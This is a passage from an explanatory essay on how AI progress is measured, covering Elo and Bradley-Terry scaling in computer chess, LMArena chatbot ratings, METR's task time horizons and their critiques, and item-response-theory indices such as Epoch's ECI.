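Measured in Bradley-Terry strength, the chess results of Thompson and colleagues follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. Returns to each unit of compute diminish on this scale, since four times the strength takes ten times the compute. Thompson and colleagues describe the results as exponential growth in compute producing only linear gains, and contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume, but the contrast comes from measuring gains in Elo. In Hex, returns measured in Bradley-Terry strength are increasing.

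The historical figures also mix the effects of compute and better software. Variation in compute accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go, but software improved over the same decades, so a simple fit can attribute gains from software to compute. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tests Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, at the speed of older machines. The results suggest that it could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC in 1997, whereas actual PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more compute improves performance. That is good evidence that compute has an effect, but it doesn't show that all 242 points come from compute.

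### What more search buys

A cleaner test keeps the program fixed and changes only how much it searches. In 2013 the chess enthusiast Kai Laskos did this by matching the program Houdini 3 against a copy of itself that examined twice as many positions per move. He posted the results on the TalkChess forum as *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. He played about 5,000 games at each of the first six levels of search, 2,000 at each of the next three and 1,000 at each level after that.

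The first doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000 positions, added 303 Elo points, and the eleventh, from about 2 million to 4 million, added 79. All eleven together added about 1,920. Laskos later tested a thirteenth doubling, which took three days to play and added 68. The last column below leaves out draws and converts the ratio of wins to losses into Elo points.

| Doubling | Positions per move | Elo gain | Draws | Elo gain without draws |
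|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 → 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 416 |
| 3 | 8,000 → 16,000 | 237 | 23% | 357 |
| 5 | 32,000 → 64,000 | 179 | 33% | 305 |
| 7 | 128,000 → 256,000 | 136 | 43% | 268 |
| 9 | 512,000 → 1 million | 115 | 51% | 273 |
| 11 | 2 million → 4 million | 79 | 61% | 223 |
| 13 | 8 million → 16 million | 68 | 67% | 234 |

This line bends, unlike the lines for training compute, so returns per doubling can diminish even on an unbounded scale. On the strength scale, strength grew faster than search up to around half a million positions, then more slowly as the gain per doubling fell below 120 Elo points.

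Draws explain a good part of the bend. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that amounts to a gap of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the gap would be about 390. In the Houdini series, the usual gain halves between the seventh and thirteenth doublings, while the gain without draws falls from 268 to 234, a drop that could easily be chance. Laskos likewise concluded that the ratio of wins to losses was roughly constant at long thinking times. Over the whole series, though, the gain without draws falls by more than 40%, mostly in the first seven doublings.

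In the thread *Doubling of time control*, another tester found the same pattern with the program Komodo 9.3, playing 3,000 games per match. One reader called this a fundamental flaw in the Elo model. He argued that a program that searches for an hour clearly chooses better moves than one that searches for a second, even if the extra time mostly produces draws. His complaint is fair if the rating is supposed to measure the quality of the moves, but Elo measures only how much the better moves change the result.

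Draws cannot explain every such decline. In fastgm's *Elo gain by core doubling*, the gain from each doubling of Komodo 14's processor threads fell from 78 Elo points to 4, while draws rose only from 68% to 84%. With draws excluded, the gain still falls from about 290 points to about 26. This may be partly because a search is hard to divide among many processors. The last doubling also put 128 threads on a chip with 64 cores, so it fell well short of doubling the computing power.

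Houdini may also have been getting close to perfect play, where there is little left to gain, though gains from search also flatten for players that are nowhere near perfect. Jones varied the amount of search for individual Hex networks and found an S-shaped curve for each, with the weaker networks levelling off well below perfect play. In chess, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that one network of the program Leela gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling beyond 400,000 positions per move. Chess programs have since become much stronger. In the ratings of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish improved by 470 points between versions 9 and 18 at short thinking times and by 268 at the longest. A program that gains little from more search may keep repeating its own misjudgements, and a better program can play better with the same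 compute.

Programs also differ in how much search helps them. *A closer look at chess scalings* reports that going from about 1 million to about 16 million positions per move added 318 Elo points to Houdini 3 but only 97 to Stockfish 8. Some of the Stockfish matches had only 100 games, so the individual steps are unreliable, but the difference in the totals is large. There is no general figure for Elo points gained per doubling in chess, and the 50 to 70 that chess programmers often quote is at best a rule of thumb for particular programs at particular speeds.

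Playing against a copy might also distort the result, because the faster player searches everything its opponent searches and a little more. *Elo versus speed* tested three programs at several speeds, both against their own copies and against each other. The average gain over all the speed increases was about 163 Elo points against copies and 140 against other programs, so self-play seems to exaggerate the gains by about a sixth. Self-play doesn't obviously explain why the gains shrink, since Houdini played itself at every level.

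The total of 1,920 points is probably also too high because adding up the gains from successive doublings tends to give a larger figure than a direct match. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 played itself with two, four and eight times as much thinking time. At the fastest setting, the gains from three successive doublings add up to 286 points, but a direct match with an eightfold advantage gave 253. The sums were higher in most of the other comparisons too. Over eleven doublings the error could be considerable, and it would be hard to check with a direct match, because a player rated 1,920 points lower would score about one point in 63,000 games.

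### The rating of perfect chess

The Elo formula has no maximum rating, but a game can have one. In chess, either one side can force a win from the starting position or both sides can force at least a draw. A player who always followed a best strategy and played each colour equally often would therefore average at least half the points against any opponent. Under the Elo model, a higher-rated opponent would average more than half the points against this player, so nobody can have a higher rating.

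The gap between perfect play and any weaker player is also finite if the weaker player has some chance of not losing, as even a player who moves at random does. Suppose chess is a draw with perfect play, a game lasts 40 moves, and only one of 35 legal moves is good enough each time. The random player will then find all 40 good moves about once in 10⁶² games, which puts perfect play at most about 25,000 points above random play. This bound is too loose to be useful as an estimate, but it shows that the scale has a ceiling. On such a scale, the lead of a developer with more compute must eventually shrink, just as it does for accuracy.

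Much lower estimates of the rating of perfect play come from asking how often strong players could avoid defeat. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan reasoned that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty, the opponent's rating must be under 3600. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of notes from Regan's course at the University at Buffalo, applies the argument to Stockfish 17. If the program could score 25% against every possible opponent, no opponent could be more than about 200 points above it, and perfect play would be rated no higher than the 3800s. Regan considers the 25% plausible, but it can't be tested directly without a perfect player.

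| Method | Estimated rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Zero error, in a fit of ratings to the quality of moves | 3571 |
| A 2800 player draws one game in fifty | below 3600 |
| Stockfish 17 scores 25% against anyone | no higher than the 3800s |
| Limit of curves fitted to Critter, Komodo and Gaviota | 4174, 4210 and 4508 |
| Sum of all future gains from doubling Houdini's search | 4810 to 4877 |

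The estimates use different rating pools, so the differences between them are not exact. Estimates made by extending a curve are especially sensitive to added data. In the forum thread *Elo Increase per Doubling*, three more levels of search raised the estimated limit for Gaviota from 3701 to 4578, and the programmer Don Dailey began to doubt that he was fitting the right kind of curve. Two more doublings lowered Laskos's estimate by 67 points. The method based on move quality is limited instead by the chess program that judges the moves. By 2025 Regan was warning that his data could not support any estimate above about 3100 without other evidence, because the judging program was itself only about that strong.

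By 2020 Laskos had stopped giving a general Elo figure for perfect play. He explained in *Doubling of time control* that the rating depends on the openings, the opponents and the treatment of draws. A perfect player that chose arbitrarily among drawing moves might give up every advantage and let much weaker programs draw, so its rating could be below that of an imperfect program. Another perfect player, which also never made a losing move but set traps for its opponents, could have a far higher rating.

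The choice of opponent also matters well below perfect play, because a single rating can't capture how one player's strengths match another's weaknesses. In *13 years of computer chess*, the latest Komodo started without a knight against an older Komodo, drew three of 404 games and lost the rest. That result put the knight's value at well over 1,000 Elo points, although earlier tests against unrelated programs had put it at about 700.

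### Ratings from people's preferences

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that rates chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A win means that one person preferred one answer, perhaps because it was correct, clear, friendly or long. A chatbot rated 20 points above another wins about 53% of the votes between them, and one rated 100 points above wins about 64%.

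The mix of requests can limit how far apart two chatbots' ratings get, even though no perfect strategy caps them. Suppose two models do equally well on the 80% of requests that are easy, and the better model wins every vote on the rest. It then gets half the votes on easy requests and all the votes on the others, or 60% in total, which is a lead of only 70 Elo points. Even an enormous improvement in the better model could not widen that lead on the same mix of requests. If 90% of requests are easy, the maximum lead is 35 points. Chess testers have a similar problem with draws, and deal with it by starting games from positions that favour one side. The equivalent for chatbots would be a separate rating for hard requests.

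Style is harder to deal with. If voters like long answers with headings and bullet points, a developer can raise a model's rating without making it more capable. LMArena's correction adds a term for style to the model:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = (ability of *i* − ability of *j*) + *w* × (difference in style)

The fit estimates *w* from all the votes, and the ratings leave out its effect. But the correction may also remove some real quality, since a longer answer sometimes explains more.

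A chatbot's rating also depends on which rivals it faces and what visitors ask. In the pure Bradley-Terry model, adding new players does not change the true gaps between the old ones. In practice, new rivals may expose different weaknesses, and visitors change their requests as they learn what chatbots can do. A rise in rating over a year can therefore reflect a change in the visitors as well as in the chatbots. LMArena has also let developers test private versions before release, and a developer who tests many versions and publishes the highest-rated one benefits partly from luck. The ratings do not give a return to compute directly, because leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used.

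Comparisons of finished work come closer to what employers pay for. In GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's report, spreadsheet or design with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which. The way ties are counted can change how the model appears to perform. If a model wins 30% of the comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50%, it is "as good as or better than" the expert half the time, which suggests equality. Counting each tie as half a win gives the model a score of 40%, which puts it 70 Elo points below the expert. The testing company Artificial Analysis also derives Elo ratings from comparisons between models on GDPval tasks, with a language model as the judge. A report earns one win whether it is slightly tidier than its rival or avoids a ruinous mistake.

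## Task time horizons and the case for exponential progress

A time horizon rates a model against tasks instead of other models, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. On this scale the best models have improved roughly exponentially, from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026. The trend has held up in most reanalyses, although the horizon of any single model could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But exponential growth over time doesn't show that each unit of compute adds as much to the horizon as the last, because effective compute has grown exponentially too, and probably faster.

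### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks that a computer can score. The original suite, which Kwa and colleagues described in 2025, had 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
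| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR next hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where nobody produced a usable time, researchers estimated one.

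METR then has an AI agent, a model combined with software that lets it use tools, attempt each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length for a person, and σ is the logistic curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. The fitted parameters are *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8 would succeed on 95% of three-minute tasks, 75% of half-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

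The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

*h*₈₀ = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

which comes to 21 minutes for the model in the example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A developer also cannot get a long horizon by stringing short tasks together. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

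The formula is closely related to an Elo rating. It can be rewritten as

*p* = *h*^β / (*h*^β + *t*^β)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula for a model of strength *h*^β playing against a task of strength *t*^β. If all models have the same slope, each doubling of the horizon therefore adds a fixed number of Elo points, about 96 for a slope of 0.8. Exponential growth in the horizon and steady growth in Elo would then be two descriptions of the same progress. The assumption of a common slope seems reasonable. When METR's Alexander Barry compared ways of fitting the data in March 2026, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a version with one slope for every model was best at predicting results he had left out of the fit.

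### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affected the growth rate.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
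| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

These figures come from different versions of the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the first version was running out of hard tasks by early 2026, since most took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, had 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that 31 of them take at least eight hours, up from 14 in the first version. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that the old seven-month doubling time equals growth of about 3.3 times a year, and estimates from the new results that growth has been about ten times a year since 2024. Researchers still dispute whether the growth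 rate really changed in 2024.

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 uses a new suite, TH2, with much longer tasks. Faisal's (2026) summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Faisal adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is hard to avoid, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, but it makes the longest horizons less trustworthy than the early ones. The METR report also includes a capability index called the MCI, which has its own statistical model.

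Kinniment and colleagues also tested work that a computer cannot score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's own researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's rating of models on this task still rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

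There are still too few judgment tasks to support a trend line like the one for software. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The gap may exist because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If so, the time horizon measures progress on the kind of work that current training methods improve most.

### Why small gains in reliability become long horizons

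A model's accuracy on short questions can stay almost flat while its horizon grows many times over. As with the five-token sums, a model that gets each step right with probability *q* completes *n* independent steps without a mistake with probability *q*^*n*. The number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of *s* is then

*n* = ln *s* / ln *q*

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
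|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For small per-step error rates, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Each additional "nine" of reliability therefore multiplies the horizon by ten, even though going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on an accuracy chart.

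Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built on this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, arguing that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. To test execution alone, they gave models a plan and the facts needed to carry it out, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

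The experiment also showed that the steps were not independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering largely did. The simple formula can therefore overstate how far a model will get if it uses accuracy measured on the first few steps.

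Ord had proposed a similar model for METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, its success rate halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This has the advantage of needing only one number per model. It implies that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

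METR's estimates fall faster. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The table compares the horizons on that curve with those of an agent with a constant half-life of 12 hours.

| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
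| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The last row extrapolates from both curves, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. But the table shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

Real agents depart from the half-life model partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent given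 METR's fitted success rates. A 50% horizon is therefore closer to meaning that a model can do half the tasks of that length than that it has an even chance on each one.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the simplest formula rules out. If an agent makes errors just as often but repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate falls to a tenth and its horizon becomes ten times as long. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of such an improvement in transcripts of failed attempts. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32.

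The two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which tests models on mathematical programming puzzles, finds that exponential decay and METR's logistic curve rank models in much the same order and give similar horizons. Barry tried the Weibull curve, a more flexible version of exponential decay in which the risk of failure can fall or rise during a task. It predicted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve. The data are insufficient to determine which mechanism is right, so METR's formula is best understood as a convenient summary.

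### What the trend implies about compute

If horizons grow exponentially while compute also grows exponentially, the horizon is a power of compute:

*h* ∝ *C*^*k*

The exponent *k* is the logarithm of the yearly growth in horizon divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. If *k* is less than 1, each extra unit of compute adds less to the horizon than the last, even if the horizon rises steeply when plotted by date. The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for a frontier developer give a rough estimate of *k*.

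| Measure of compute | Growth per year | *k* if the horizon doubles in 7 months | *k* if it doubles in 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 0.73 | 1.43 |
| Effective compute | 14× | 0.45 | 0.87 |

At the older pace, the horizon grew more slowly than both training compute and effective compute, so returns to both diminished. At the newer pace, it has grown faster than training compute but still more slowly than effective compute. Doubling the horizon took about 4.7 times as much effective compute at the older pace and 2.2 times at the newer one. These figures depend on the assumed growth rates, especially the rate for algorithms, which is hard to measure. They are also based on the assumption that the whole trend comes from training, although newer models often use more compute on each task as well.

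Even the lowest exponent in the table is well above 0.155, the exponent at which loss falls with compute. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as reducible loss, doubling the horizon would take about 90 times as much compute. So the compounding of small errors cannot explain the trend if error rates merely follow the loss. Agents must have improved faster than the loss did at the skills that long tasks require. Kwa and colleagues credit better reasoning, tool use and reliability, and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes.

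In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that developing better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers need it to run experiments. Since horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that a slowdown in compute would slow the horizon in proportion. Using OpenAI's projected spending, they found that an 80% horizon of one month could arrive as much as seven years later than if the trend simply continued. Their supporting experiments were limited, and a shared steady rise over time is weak evidence that one quantity caused the other. Still, their assumption that progress needs ever more compute is at least as plausible as assuming that the trend will continue whatever developers spend.

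Performance also depends on the compute spent during the task. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on simulated cyberattacks, one of which had 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent could use. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. For a single model, each doubling of tokens therefore added about the same amount to performance, while the gain from each additional token fell sharply.

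METR limits the tokens and time available to each agent but checks that the budget was large enough. The horizon therefore shows roughly what a model can do when money isn't the main constraint, and two models with equal horizons may differ greatly in cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found moderate evidence that costs are rising exponentially, even per hour of human work replaced. Some of the growth in horizons may come from higher spending per task, which a developer cannot keep increasing faster than the value of the work.

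### How far off the estimates could be

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because there are too few long tasks. This shortage also makes the estimate sensitive to the method. Barry recalculated the estimate with several changes to the method, all of which seemed reasonable or revealing.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
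| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon falls by three hours even though its results improve. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted slope gentler. With few long tasks to constrain it, the gentler curve also falls more slowly at longer task lengths and crosses 50% later. Without these failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

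The difference between private and public tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry suspected the result simply showed how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length, which lengthens the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, he added extra noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warned against putting much weight on the result, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes made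 no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

All of these figures lie inside METR's original interval, and an error of this size matters less on an exponential trend than it may seem to. If horizons double every four months, a model whose true horizon is half the reported one is only four months behind. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single point for a related reason. A suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

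That reply works less well for errors that affect only the newest models. Barry estimates that noise in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. That noise would therefore have made the last part of the line too steep. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the 1.1 suite. The new suite has the longer tasks needed to measure models in that range, but most of its human times are estimates, which add another source of error.

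*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. When the uncertainty in each task's length was carried through to the final results, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

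The same analysis found a bias in the opposite direction from Barry's. METR averages only the successful attempts, but someone who gives up after five hours also provides evidence that the task is long. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The two corrections might roughly cancel out, though nobody has yet combined them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than reported.

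### What the logarithm of human time leaves out

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *BRIDGE* (2026) supports this as a rough rule. It estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' successes and failures, and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in more detail by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. For AI, a half-hour task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one, which explains why the step from 3 to 30 minutes was so easy. The curve fitted held-out tasks better than the straight line did, and most of the improvement in fit came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many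 of them from the GPT-4 era.

This is a serious problem for anyone who compares two short stretches of the chart, but it does less damage to the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth, and one of their results partly vindicates METR's chart. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the estimates to fit METR's axis, the results almost matched METR's horizons and explained 99.6% of the variation. They concluded that METR's straight-line method may accidentally be measuring ability on the tasks better than it measures time.

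The flat stretch also makes extrapolation riskier. The relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay straight for tasks lasting weeks or months. If the curve flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models, and if it steepens, they could stall while models keep improving. For other kinds of work, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty at all. METR found that it was a poor guide to AI success on questions about videos.

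### The argument that growth has already slowed

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) questioned whether time horizons are growing exponentially. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then straight, and finally flat. They fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. This contradicted Kwa and colleagues, who had placed any inflection far in the future.

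The disagreement comes partly from the choice of scale. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On that scale, an error of a few seconds in GPT-2's horizon barely affects the fit, and the handful of models with horizons above an hour determine the shape of the curve. Their S-curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its line to minimise that error. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter. METR objects to such fits in general because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings.

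Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it would have to level off below about four and a half hours. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, 9 February 2026, and the whole confidence interval was above that ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, so the simple S-curve has clearly failed as a forecast.

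Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the reasoning that developers began to train into them in 2024. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves can keep growing rapidly as long as one technology takes off while another levels off. On this view, the exponential trend continues only if breakthroughs keep coming.

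METR's November results show no slowdown after June 2026, which counts against the predicted date. They don't refute the broader idea, because a new source of improvement would also sustain the trend. Ge and colleagues said the data could not rule out either alternative, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. A long trend is some evidence that new methods tend to arrive in time, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will.

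### How far the trend carries over to ordinary work

The most direct challenge to the horizon lengths on the chart comes from AI companies' own records. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data for models of similar ability. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google, which would make the extrapolated horizons roughly nine and six hours.

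Part of the gap probably comes from whom the model is compared with. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long they take employees who know the work, the same model would have a much shorter horizon on their scale. That could explain much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

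Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features typical of everyday projects, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the task set. METR has since found exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. These trends are the best reply to the objection, because a constant gap between tests and real work would delay the practical effects without changing the doubling time.

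But the gap may not be constant. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. This finding covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. If the gap keeps widening on a fixed set of ordinary tasks, the doubling time of 3.6 months will apply only to work that can be checked automatically.

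## Ability scores from item response theory

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Item response theory (IRT), which began in school testing, instead estimates difficulty from test results, so a question counts as hard if able test-takers get it wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method to combine dozens of benchmarks into one ability score. On its scale, each doubling of training compute has added a roughly constant amount of ability, so each extra unit of compute adds less than the last. The scale has no maximum, but its scores become imprecise once a model passes nearly every test. A single score also hides strengths and weaknesses in particular skills, which becomes a serious problem when people and AI models share one scale.

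### From exam questions to ability

Suppose one student gets 70% on an easy exam and another gets 50% on a hard one. The two marks don't show who is better. If enough other students took both exams, though, their results show how much harder the second one is, and a teacher can correct for it. IRT makes this correction for every question at once. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ:

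P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the student's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

This is an Elo rating with questions as opponents. If the student's strength is e^θ and the question's strength is e^δ, the formula becomes

P(correct) = e^θ / (e^θ + e^δ)

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 174 turns them into Elo points. Questions never play each other, so only the students who tried both can show which of two questions is harder.

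The two-parameter model adds a discrimination α for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

When α is large, the chance of success rises steeply with ability, so the question separates students just below its difficulty from those just above it. When α is small, weak students often get the question right and strong ones often get it wrong, perhaps because the wording is confusing.

METR's time-horizon formula has the same form as the IRT formula, with the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as its difficulty. METR fits a separate slope for each AI model tested, whereas IRT fits one for each question.

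### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability, and *D* and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and gentle when they range from easy to hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

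| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Elo equivalent of 10 ECI points | 139 | 365 |

The last row shows how the two-parameter model differs from Elo. In Elo, a given rating lead multiplies the odds by the same factor against every opponent. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, so ECI points can't be converted to Elo points at a fixed rate.

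An example shows how the index combines benchmarks and what happens when one saturates. Suppose an old exam has a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.15, and a new exam has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.10.

| Model | Ability | Old exam | New exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 82% | 8% |
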